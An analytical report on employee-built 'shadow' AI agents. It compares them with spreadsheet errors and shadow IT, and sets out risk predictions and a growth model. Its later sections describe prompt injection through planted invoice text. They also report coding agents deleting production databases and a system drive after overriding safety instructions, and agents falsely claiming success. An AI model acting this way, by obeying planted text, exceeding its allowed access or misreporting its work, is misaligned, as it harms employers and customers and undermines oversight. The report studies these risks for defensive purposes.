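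PHE found the problem on the night of 2 October. Its investigation identified 15,841 cases from the previous eight days missing from the daily figures, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. To fix it, staff split the data into smaller spreadsheets, according to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*. Digital Health (2020) reported that PHE had passed every outstanding case to contact tracers by 1am on 3 October.

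PHE told Computer Weekly that everyone who tested positive got their result in the normal way (*Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported*, 2020). The harm came from the delay in tracing their contacts. Tracers should ideally reach contacts within 48 hours, but for the oldest missing cases about a week had passed. The official figures were also badly wrong while ministers were deciding on local restrictions. The BBC found that the week's count for North West England rose by 92.6% once the missing tests were added, though a small part of the increase came from later results.

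The cases disappeared because of Excel's row limit, which was public and decades old, but the limit does not explain why nobody noticed for a week. Comparing the number of records the laboratories sent with the number that reached the daily count would have exposed the gap on the first day. The BBC blamed "ill-thought-out use" of Excel, which seems right, because the mistakes were choosing that format and failing to check the output.

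### TransAlta's bids

TransAlta, a Canadian power company, made a simpler mistake in 2003 while bidding for contracts that protect against the cost of congestion on New York's electricity transmission lines. An employee misaligned the rows of an Excel file when cutting and pasting, which matched prices to the wrong contracts. The company submitted the file, bought more contracts than it had intended, at higher prices, and could not withdraw the bids. It put the loss at US$24 million.

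Here the spreadsheet error accounts for nearly the whole loss, since nobody at TransAlta had decided to take the risk. The chief executive said staff had missed the mistake in their final check before submission, which isn't surprising given how many errors a single inspection misses. A second person comparing the bids with the intended prices might have caught it, as might a rule blocking bids far above the usual range. This account comes from the company, which had little reason to look for deeper failings.

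### What researchers learned about shadow IT

The errors at all three organisations were in spreadsheets they knew about. JPMorgan's reviewers had examined the model, PHE's templates were part of its official reporting, and TransAlta used its file for ordinary business. So approval did not prevent the errors. Software that the IT department doesn't know about has the same weaknesses, and nobody outside the department that uses it can look for them.

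*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic publications from 2000 to 2018. It uses "shadow IT" only for systems that a department hides from the IT organisation, and "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs openly. The publications explain how shadow IT arises better than they measure it. Sixty-three used qualitative methods, mostly interviews and case studies, and only 16 were quantitative.

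Other writers often cite this review for the claim that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have. The claim appears in the review's introduction, which cites a 2015 trade article for it, but Canale and Soulis present it as the review's conclusion. An article with the same title as the one cited, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports a study by Cisco, the network equipment company. The evidence therefore comes from a vendor, not from the 107 publications reviewed.

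Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reports that IT departments estimated they used 51 cloud services on average, while network traffic showed 730. The data came from large customers of a Cisco service for discovering cloud use, between January 2013 and July 2015. CIO Dive reports that in a later round the estimate was 91 and the number found was about 1,120. It also quotes Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, whose own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% to 40%. If he meant the share of services that IT didn't know about, the comparable figure from Cisco's first round is 93%.

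IT chiefs almost certainly underestimate shadow IT, since they can't count what is hidden from them. It is unclear by how much, because Cisco's figures, like Reco's count of unsanctioned AI tools, come from a vendor and don't show how many employees are involved.

### After discovery

Canale and Soulis also cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after the organisations using them found out. The researchers interviewed people at companies based in Germany and Switzerland who had built, used or managed the systems. The organisations replaced 11 systems, shut down four without a replacement and kept 12. The IT department took over four of those 12, and the departments that had built the other eight kept control of them.

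Organisations mostly dropped or replaced shadow systems when they had technical and human problems at the same time. A recycling company's lorry-routing system ran on an outdated version of Windows, and the software firm building it went bankrupt, so the company dropped it. At an IT services firm, an employee's home-made database had chaotic data, depended entirely on him, and had contributed to serious planning failures or near misses. The firm replaced it but kept his knowledge by asking him to help build the new version.

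Good systems tended to survive, especially widely used ones. The organisations discontinued only two of eight large systems. A mid-sized bank found a hidden system that delivered market data to its departments. It worked well and many people relied on it, so the IT department took it over. A reinsurance company let a department keep its own disaster simulation, partly because the IT department lacked the knowledge to run it.

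These 27 cases don't show how shadow systems usually turn out. The researchers could study only systems that had been discovered and that someone was willing to discuss, and they relied on one person's account for most of them. They would have missed a system that worked unnoticed until its builder retired, or one that caused a loss too embarrassing to describe. Still, 12 of the 27 systems survived, which suggests that shadow IT is not simply a mess to clear up.

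### Evidence of benefits

Employees build these systems because they are useful. A third of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed mention productivity gains, the same share that mention risks to security or privacy. In one case, employees built a web platform for construction drawings, order scheduling and price calculations to help sales staff and engineers manage orders. Other research in the review suggests that people perform better with applications they made themselves.

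There is less evidence of financial gains. Klotz and colleagues found that the expected economic benefits had occurred in only a few cases, such as lower transport costs at one company. People also rate their own applications as better than other people's, but these ratings are weak evidence given Panko's findings on overconfidence.

The problems with shadow IT often appear later, and someone else may have to deal with them. One or two employees typically build a shadow IT system and write little documentation, so it may stop working when they leave. For example, an employee might build a database that immediately saves them an hour a week, and a colleague might inherit it three years later with no explanation of how it works. The system's data may also gradually stop matching the official records, and departments can end up paying for the same thing twice.

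Better official software may not solve the problem either. One study in the review found that employees who used shadow systems and employees who didn't considered the official system equally useful. If that holds elsewhere, some people build their own tools even when they have no particular complaint about the ones they were given.

### The controls that followed

The first major legal pressure on companies to control their spreadsheets came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although it doesn't mention spreadsheets. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. The controls have to cover any spreadsheet that produces a figure in the accounts.

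Companies and their auditors responded by listing the spreadsheets that feed the company's accounts, then ranking them by how much money depends on them and how complicated they are. The highest-ranked files get the strictest controls: restricted access, a record of every change, and an independent check of the formulas. Spreadsheets that don't affect the accounts, such as a department's phone list, get no controls.

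Organisations have to rank spreadsheets for inspection because thorough inspection is so slow. One inspector spending three days on each of the 65,806 files in Panko's example of two organisations would need about 900 years of working time. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) presents a program that picks out files for auditors. Finding the errors inside a chosen file is still hard, and *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) repeats Panko's 1998 judgement that no "silver bullet" does it efficiently.

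Bank supervisors went further, with rules about models in general. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that the Fed numbered SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A spreadsheet that calculates value at risk (VaR) is a model under this definition, but one that adds up invoices is not. The regulators expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers test them and challenge their assumptions.

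Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator asks these banks to keep a full inventory of their models and sort them into tiers by risk. It also asks them to consider similar controls for important calculations that fall outside the definition of a model. Those controls could cover some simple but critical spreadsheets that would otherwise be missed.

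Nobody appears to have published a comparison of spreadsheet error rates before and after any of these rules. The 85 careful inspections that Panko relies on all date from 2001 or earlier, before Sarbanes-Oxley, so they can't provide one. In their section 404 reports, companies assess their whole system of controls and don't count wrong formulas, so those reports don't help much either. Fourteen years after the Act, Panko wrote that few developers or companies had adopted the heavy testing recommended in the research.

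The London Whale case tests one control, independent model review. SR 11-7 was less than ten months old when JPMorgan changed its VaR model, and the bank had the independent review that the guidance asked for. The reviewers identified the manual spreadsheets as a source of error, but the bank kept using the model without automating it. Nobody found the faulty formula until the losses prompted a closer look. Such a review can find a weakness, but it prevents little unless the reviewers can also stop people from using the model until someone fixes it.

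## What that history predicts about agents

Spreadsheets and shadow IT are a guide to shadow agents only if the causes of the earlier trouble are also present in agents. Employees set up all three for themselves, but that similarity alone is not enough. The comparison also depends on whether agents have new properties that would change the outcome.

### What agents share with spreadsheets

The clearest similarity between spreadsheets and agents is that people who aren't programmers can make them with little effort. A finance analyst could always build a spreadsheet in a morning without asking anyone, and now she can build an agent the same way. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) analyses 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. It borrows a description of end-user computing as the "dark matter" of corporate IT, because there is so much of it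 and IT managers see so little of it.

Employees probably don't test agents much either, though nobody appears to have studied this. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* reports that lack of time was the most common reason people gave for not building better spreadsheets. Someone who builds an agent to save a few hours a week is also unlikely to spend several days testing it.

Colleagues also come to depend on a home-made tool without knowing how it works, or that it exists. If the analyst's ledger feeds the monthly accounts, everyone who reads the accounts depends on her agent. An error can then go unnoticed for a long time. Thorne and Collins describe one in a hospital's ventilation design that remained in a spreadsheet for eight years.

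Finally, the maker may leave. In 2026 an Australian horse race, the Hobart Cup, was about 37 metres too short because of a spreadsheet of starting positions. The experienced staff who knew that it needed a correction had left, and nobody had written the correction down. An agent that runs with the analyst's permissions will probably stop when IT closes her account, and her colleagues may not know what used to fill in the ledger. If the agent has its own key to a service, it may keep running with no owner, whereas a spreadsheet does nothing until someone opens it.

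### Where the analogy breaks down

Malik (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Not Shadow IT With a Better Marketing Budget*, rejects the comparison with shadow IT altogether. Malik works for KnowBe4, which sells software for controlling agents. Malik argues that shadow IT put data in the wrong place, where it did nothing until somebody used it, while an employee who connects an agent gives it authority to act in her name.

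This is right about agents but understates the harm older tools have done. Spreadsheet errors have led to overpaid staff and binding bids at the wrong price. In those cases a person or another system acted on the wrong number, and a person sometimes notices when a number looks odd. In laboratory studies, people inspecting spreadsheets catch about 60% of the errors. If the analyst caught that many while typing figures into the ledger, removing her from the process would let through two and a half times as many errors. The real effect is probably smaller, because someone copying figures isn't looking for mistakes.

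More agents can now make changes without a person in between. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. Tools that make changes, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the downloads were for software development, so they reflect the trend among programmers better than in finance departments.

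Agents also vary from run to run. An agent may handle an invoice correctly on Monday and get the same invoice wrong on Tuesday, so one check can miss the problem. A broken formula, by contrast, gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same figures, so one careful check can find it and one correction can fix it.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 50 professional tasks five times each and graded every result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of the tasks got different grades across the five runs. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks run with mostly newer models, 68 of 180 passes came with at least one failure in the repeat runs.

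These tasks are hard, so an agent that enters invoices should be more consistent. But an employee is likely to run only a quick trial, and even a little variation makes that unreliable. If an agent enters each invoice correctly nine times out of ten, a trial of five invoices will show no mistakes 59% of the time (0.9^5). The analyst would then conclude that the agent works, but at 50 invoices a week it would get about five wrong.

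Better models don't necessarily solve this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is outcome consistency, which for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A spreadsheet with a broken formula would score 1, so consistency alone is not enough. More recently, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on the professional tasks.

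Agents also differ from spreadsheets because they read text written by strangers and may treat part of it as an instruction. An invoice could include a sentence telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A spreadsheet would normally just store the sentence. Thorne and Collins put only one of their 121 cases under security exploitation, so the history of spreadsheets provides almost no basis for predicting how often such attacks on agents will succeed.

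### What agents could do better

Agents can be easier to investigate than spreadsheets because an agent program can save each request the model made and each result it received. An investigator could then see which invoice led to which ledger entry. Spreadsheets rarely keep such a history. Using saved records and repeat runs, Sediqin and colleagues rejected 104 of the 180 passes on Terminal-Bench, 90 of them without a model's judgement. However, they had a grader for every task, and an employer can't read the logs of an agent it doesn't know about.

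A model can also check work. It could compare every ledger entry with its invoice, which people do badly because it is dull. It might catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, which an ordinary formula can't do. Thorne and Collins expect AI to reduce small slips such as typing errors, but warn that it may repeat a systematic mistake everywhere.

However, an agent's report that it has finished is not a reliable check. Across 97 of the professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed between 17 and 55 false claims of success for each model. Using a second model as the checker may not help much. They cite a study in which no model scored above 0.65 at spotting such claims, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary code that compares the total of the invoices with the total added to the ledger would be a better safeguard, and the analyst could ask her agent to write it if she thought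 to.

### Four predictions

The shared properties support four predictions. The cut-offs in the last column are arbitrary, but without them almost any outcome would fit.

| Prediction | Property behind it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories of agents will be incomplete | Non-specialists can make agents cheaply, without asking | Independent scans of many employers find at least nine in ten agents already on the registry |
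| Errors will be common but large losses rare | Makers test little, and most tasks have low stakes | Audits find that most agents run for months without error, or that over 1% a year cause a serious loss |
| Some agents will become essential, and employers will adopt them | Colleagues depend on tools they didn't make | Employers shut down nearly all the agents they find, replace none, and the work carries on |
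| Strict controls will follow losses | Untested tools seem to work until one visibly fails | Most employers require independent tests before any widely reported loss, or large losses bring no new controls |

The safest prediction is that inventories of these agents will be incomplete, because organisations struggle to list even software that they know is important. In 2013 the British government finished a review, led by Nicholas Macpherson of the Treasury, of the models behind its policies. *Review of quality assurance* reported on work to map "business critical" models across government. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register of their business critical models, and that government bodies were using six different definitions of the term. Some departments may have kept lists that they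 didn't publish. But these models were official and the effort to map them had a senior sponsor, and an employer looking for shadow agents has neither advantage. Agent-building tools that register every new agent automatically could make the inventory complete for agents made with them, but not for scripts on laptops.

Evidence that errors are frequent and large losses are rare comes from *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, which audited 25 working spreadsheets and confirmed each error with the person who had built the file. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and the other 16 had 117 between them. Of those errors, 47 changed nothing. Researchers could calculate a percentage effect for 66 of the rest, of which 47 changed a result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error was worth over $100 million.

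The harm an error does depends more on what the tool is used for than on the kind of error. Thorne and Collins contrast a £5.2 million arithmetic mistake that helped to bring down Conviviality, a fragile British drinks company, with a similar mistake in an American county, where correcting it revealed $330,000 of extra revenue. Most employees' agents will probably do work about as important as the work most employees' spreadsheets do. People don't seem to take more care when more is at stake. One of the best files in the audit scheduled staff at a medical practice, while the spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate billions of dollars in tax were confusing and full of errors.

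"Rare" here means rare for each agent. If one agent in 1,000 caused a serious loss each year, a company with 60 agents would have one about every 17 years, while a country with a million agents would have about 1,000 a year. News reports could therefore make the typical agent look much more dangerous than it is. The prediction that serious losses will be rare is still the one most likely to fail, because it assumes that agents' losses resemble those from spreadsheets. Large losses could be more common than the audit suggests, because agents can act before anyone looks at the result and strangers can try to manipulate them.

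Organisations kept 12 of the 27 shadow systems in the study described earlier after discovering them, including most of the widely used ones, which suggests that employers will adopt some agents too. Adoption can also mean building an official replacement for a tool that has become too important. In 2025 the Williams Formula One team retired a 20,000-cell Excel workbook that had run its car-building process and moved the work to properly engineered systems. Agents may be easier to replace because much of what they do is written in plain language, so an IT department could read the analyst's instructions and build its own version.

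Controls have often followed losses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed Enron's collapse. The Ministry of Defence's *Business critical models* explains that the Macpherson review followed the failed award of the InterCity West Coast rail franchise. Thorne and Collins cite a press estimate that the failure, which involved a flawed forecasting model, could cost taxpayers up to £300 million. The review led to lasting guidance on checking analysis. The UK government published *The AQuA Book* in 2015 and updated it in 2025.

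But the pattern has exceptions. American bank regulators issued their 2011 guidance on models before the London Whale losses. They withdrew it in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the replacement. The new guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as generative AI and agents, on the grounds that the latter two are new and changing quickly. The regulators do plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Losses may well lead to strict controls on agents, but this history gives little reason to expect the controls to stay strict.

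### Agents that make more agents

Spreadsheets don't create other spreadsheets unasked, so their history offers no evidence about the remaining difference: agents can make tools, including other agents. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to work out when this would lead to runaway growth. It counts artifacts, meaning unapproved things such as scripts, automations, MCP servers and agents:

*X*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d* + *s* · *f*) · *X*(*t*) + *r* · *A*(*t*)

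- *X*(*t*) is the number of unapproved artifacts in the organisation in month *t*.
- *A*(*t*) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent that month.
- *r* is the number of artifacts that each of those employees creates per month with an agent's help.
- *d* is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them.
- *f* is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic, so they can create others.
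- *s* is the number of new artifacts that each agentic one creates per month.

Each month the organisation loses *d* · *X* artifacts, and the agentic ones add *s* · *f* · *X*. The stock therefore changes by (*s* · *f* − *d*) · *X* before employees add anything. If *s* · *f* is greater than *d*, the stock grows exponentially, even if employees stop making artifacts. At the threshold, *s* · *f* = *d*, agentic artifacts add new ones as fast as others disappear.

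Below the threshold, the stock settles at the level where losses equal additions. If all *N* employees use unapproved agents, setting *X*(*t* + 1) equal to *X*(*t*) gives (*d* − *s* · *f*) · *X* = *r* · *N*, so that level is *r* · *N* / (*d* − *s* · *f*).

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with *r* = 0.5, or one new artifact per employee every two months. They report that if 15% of artifacts are removed each month, the number levels off at 10 per employee, which implies that *s* · *f* = 0.10. The table applies those values to an organisation that starts with no artifacts and where everyone uses an agent from the first month.

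| Removed per month (*d*) | Change in existing stock per month | Per employee after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5% | 8.0 | 22.3 | 177 | No limit |
| 12% | −2% | 5.4 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 25 |
| 15% | −5% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 10 |

At 5% removal, the existing stock doubles about every 14 months (ln 2 / ln 1.05), and employees' additions increase it further. Near the threshold, small differences in removal have large effects. Raising removal from 12% to 15% cuts the final stock from 25 per employee to 10. An employer could hardly tell the three cases apart in the first year, especially if it could see only some of the artifacts.

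The number of artifacts can increase greatly without runaway growth, just because people can create them easily. The result depends only on the gap between *d* and *s* · *f*, so an organisation that removes 5% of its artifacts a month and whose agents never create any by themselves follows exactly the same path as the bottom row. It also reaches 10 artifacts per employee, which Canale and Soulis put at ten times the level of classic shadow IT.

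The value of 0.10 for *s* · *f* also looks high for ordinary office work. If one artifact in ten were agentic, each agentic artifact would have to create a new artifact every month without being asked. With 5% removed each month, an artifact lasts 20 months on average, so the average artifact would leave two successors. An agent that enters invoices would rarely need to create any. Coding agents create far more, but mostly at someone's request, and those artifacts are counted in *r*.

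The model also assumes that *f* stays constant. If agents mostly create plain scripts, which can't create anything further, the agentic share of the stock will fall and growth will slow. The threshold depends on how many of the things agents make are themselves agents.

A weakness in the opposite direction is that *d* counts abandonment as removal. Abandoning a spreadsheet effectively removes it, but a forgotten agent on a schedule keeps running. Malik warns that some may run for months after the person who authorised them has left the company. If employees forget their agents without switching them off, the true value of *d* is lower than a count of agents in deliberate use would suggest.

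Canale and Soulis acknowledge the model's limits. The model is linear, so nothing in the equation can slow the stock's growth once it passes the threshold. A real organisation would run short of useful tasks, money for computing and employees' attention. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured *s*.

The nearest available data come from Stein, who looked for signs of AI coding tools in the early history of public MCP servers. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The increase shows that people increasingly use agents to build tools for other agents, which supports a higher *r*, but it doesn't show that agents build them unasked. To measure *s*, researchers would have to follow a set of agents for several months, trace everything they created and establish which items a person had requested.

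## How an agent with its user's permissions does harm

A finance analyst's agent can add a line to the ledger because the analyst can. If the tools she gave it allow, it can also delete her email, read the payroll mailbox and send messages in her name. This is inherited authority, in which the agent has the access of the person it runs for and nobody has decided what the agent itself should be able to do.

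### Why the access check passes

When the ledger software receives a request to change a record, it uses a password, login session or token to identify the account that sent it. It then checks whether that account is allowed to make the change. The agent passes because it uses the analyst's credentials and she is allowed to edit the ledger. The software doesn't check whether a person or a model chose the action. It then records her name, the time and the change in its log.

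Suppose an analyst's agent changes a supplier's bank details at 3:12 a.m. while she is asleep. The log records the change as hers. An investigator who doesn't know about the agent will suspect her, or suspect that someone stole her password. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that OAuth tokens keep working after a password change, so resetting her password may not stop the agent. Requiring a second login step, such as a code on her phone, doesn't stop it either, because she completed that step when she connected the agent.

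Some logs are more informative, because a provider that issues an OAuth token records which app holds it. An administrator can search those records for the app. Google keeps them for six months by default on many subscriptions, according to Trend Micro. But the records don't show why the agent acted, and if a script works through the analyst's logged-in browser, they may show only her name.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that agents create new identities in company systems, and that these identities often have high privileges and are hard to list and monitor. The analyst's agent creates no new identity, so a security team that lists only such identities would miss it.

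The analyst's agent can do a lot of damage even though it has no more access than she does, because employers set permissions with people in mind. She is allowed to delete any message in her mailbox, and nobody worries about it because she has no reason to delete them all. Limiting an agent to its user's access is therefore not enough to prevent serious damage, though it is common advice and one of the five main recommendations in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026).

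### Mistakes

The simplest way for an agent to do harm is to get its task wrong. If the invoice agent enters a euro amount as pounds, the company overpays the supplier unless someone notices. Access controls can't prevent this because the agent uses the analyst's account, which is allowed to add lines to the ledger.

An agent can also repeat a mistake until someone stops it. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying and spent $4,200 in three hours. A limit on steps or spending would have ended the loop, but someone building an agent in a morning may not think to set one.

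### Going beyond the task

An agent can also do something nobody asked for, often to get around an obstacle. When a step fails, the model may look for another way to finish and find a command or password it can use. The code then carries out the model's new request like any other.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent was working in Cursor, a programming tool, using Anthropic's Claude Opus model, and was supposed to stay in a test environment. After a problem with a credential, it sent the delete command to the live system. Customers' reservations disappeared. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some data was lost permanently.

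Halamish and Tokarev attribute such incidents to agents pursuing a goal beyond a limit that nobody told them about. This doesn't fit PocketOS, where they also report that the agent overrode explicit safety instructions. An instruction is only text that can influence which action the model chooses. If the agent had lacked access to the live system, the command would have failed even after the model chose it.

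In another case, a user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted much of a Windows computer's system drive, including user profiles, applications and projects, after running unattended for about 40 minutes. This case is closer to that of an employee running their own agent, since one person was using it on one machine, but the evidence is the user's own complaint on GitHub.

Neither case is known to involve a shadow agent. Halamish and Tokarev don't say that PocketOS hadn't approved its agent, or that the Windows user was breaking an employer's rules. Approved agents could have made the deletions in the same way, but the approval process might have limited what they could reach if a reviewer had asked why an agent working on a test system could delete the live one.

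### Planted instructions

Hiding an instruction in an invoice is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the analyst's instruction and the invoice together and can't reliably identify which parts to follow. If the hidden instruction is to forward last month's mail to an outside address, the agent may do so, and the email provider accepts the messages as the analyst's.

The outsider only has to get the agent to read their text, which doesn't require a password. With the analyst's agent, they could do this by emailing the invoice address. The amount of damage depends on the agent's tools. An attacker can do less with an agent that can only show the analyst a summary than with one that can send mail or change bank details.

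There is little evidence on how often this happens to companies. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach through an AI model or application, and 17% of that group, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection. The report doesn't separate agents from chatbots. In the 2026 edition, prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, but that average may also be based on few cases.

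### A breach at the supplier

The remaining danger is that someone breaks into a company that holds the agent's access. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for its customers, disclosed a breach that began this way. Secondary accounts conflict. Trend Micro first wrote that the attack had lasted about 22 months, then corrected this to two months and admitted overstating how many customers' secrets were exposed. The bulletins from the two companies involved are more reliable, though each company has an interest in pointing to the other's failings.

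The other company, Context.ai, had released a consumer product called AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications too. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attack then went as follows:

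1. An intruder got into Context.ai's cloud systems. Context.ai discovered this in March 2026 and shut those systems down, but the intruder had probably already copied some users' OAuth tokens.
2. The attacker used a stolen token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
3. From there, the attacker got into the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
4. The attacker moved further into Vercel's systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

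Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. The attacker got the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Trend Micro reports that new variables were non-sensitive by default, so a customer who had never changed the setting was exposed.

Vercel (2026) told the affected customers to replace their credentials. It later searched its logs for signs that someone had read variables, and found a few more affected accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October.

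Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests a shared login, passwords found in email or files, or another connected tool. Neither bulletin explains how the attacker first got into Context.ai, but Trend Micro traces that to password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February.

Vercel says the incident originated at Context.ai, and that the stolen access may have affected hundreds of the app's users at many organisations. *Security Update* says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to the company's workspace. Both accounts can be true, since either better protection of the tokens at Context.ai or a stricter setting at Vercel could have stopped the attack before it reached the employee's Google account.

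The Vercel employee adopted an AI app rather than building an agent. The attacker used the token directly, so no agent misbehaved. A token stolen from a calendar app with the same permissions would have worked as well. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* describes the case as shadow IT meeting shadow AI, but neither bulletin says whether Vercel allowed its staff to connect such apps.

The case is still relevant to the analyst because her agent may depend on the same kind of grant. If she builds it on an outside service, an attacker who steals that service's tokens could get into her mailbox, even if the agent never makes a mistake. The harm may reach people who had no part in the decision, such as Vercel's customers, who had no reason to know that the employee used Context.ai. Running the agent as a script on her laptop would avoid relying on that service, but malware could then steal the token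 from the laptop.

### Cyera's 188 cases

PocketOS and the Windows deletion come from a collection of incidents that Halamish and Tokarev compiled at Cyera, a data security company. They began with 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research, the security press and discussions among practitioners. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, they say, an autonomous AI system directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

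Halamish and Tokarev didn't sort the cases by whether the agent was approved, so these numbers can't show how many were unapproved. Some of the cases clearly don't involve shadow agents. One is an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business, which they attribute to the company's own internal agent. Others involve robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total, 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They report 19 cases of financial harm in the article's text but 10 in a chart. Three incidents each involved a bill of $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, which suggests that they may have counted one story more than once.

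The collection is more useful for showing how agents do damage. Of the 137 incidents with real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or destroyed code, and almost all of these involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without asking for confirmation. An employee who installs a coding agent with full access to her computer therefore takes a different risk from one whose agent can only read invoices and add ledger lines. But deletions are easy to notice, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic incidents and probably undercount those that leave no obvious trace, such as a wrong figure in a ledger.

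They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents having more freedom to act. That freedom may be part of the reason, but the number of people using coding agents probably also grew, as did interest in reporting their failures. Without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can tell from these cases whether each agent became more dangerous.

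Cyera also has a commercial interest in the article's conclusions, because it sells security for AI agents and the article recommends the kinds of controls that such companies sell. This is a reason to be careful with the totals and with the claim that these controls would have prevented most of the cases. It doesn't make the individual incidents untrue, and readers can check many of them against the public reports.

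### Agents with access to HR data

*Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey by Clutch, an online directory of business service providers. The survey is closer to this report's subject because it asked employees about agents they had built themselves. Of the more than 1,100 full-time workers surveyed, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those had succeeded. Among the builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data, including customer data (73%), employee or HR data (49%) and financial records (33%).

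Most of these agents don't seem to be shadow agents, since 71% of employees said their employers encouraged them to build agents. But an employer can encourage this without approving a particular agent for particular data, so some may still be shadow agents, though the survey doesn't show how many.

Agents can also get access to HR data more easily than one might expect. A manager's mailbox contains sick notes, complaints and discussions of pay, so any agent that can read the mailbox can read those too. Most of the employees (74%) said they knew exactly what data their agents could reach. Clutch doubts this, because an agent connected to several tools may have more access than its maker realises. The doubt seems justified when an agent inherits its user's permissions, because few people could list everything they can open with their own account.

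According to Tilo, 49% of employees said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email, and 42% said it had wrongly deleted or changed something. If the percentages refer to everyone who built an agent, such accidents are common. They may refer only to the 95% who reported a problem, but the difference would be small. The results don't show how serious the accidents were, so a draft sent too early would count the same as a leaked salary list.

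Other results suggest that many of these "agents" were simpler tools. The figures imply that 61% of the workers had built one, which is hard to believe when none of the 27 Australian operators described earlier reported any. The most common use, at 83%, was writing, editing or summarising, which a chatbot can do. Only 20% used their agents to draft email or manage an inbox, yet 49% said an agent had sent something wrongly. Agents can send messages through other tools, but the gap is large enough to suggest that respondents understood the questions differently.

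Clutch's surveys also help promote its business. Its content marketing manager at the time wrote up an earlier survey on AI at work, and the article directed readers to Clutch's list of AI companies (Hicklen, 2026). The September results are evidence that employees connect self-made AI tools to sensitive data and that the tools sometimes misfire, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

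### What a breach costs

The 2025 edition of IBM's annual study of data breaches reported that one in five breached organisations had an incident involving shadow AI, and that heavy use of shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of a breach. Both figures appear often in discussions of the subject. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations for the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the work.

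In the study, 20% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure. Every organisation studied had suffered a breach, so the 20% can't be applied to organisations in general. Shadow AI also didn't necessarily cause the incidents it was involved in. The question covered all shadow AI, including chatbots, so the results don't show how many incidents involved an agent.

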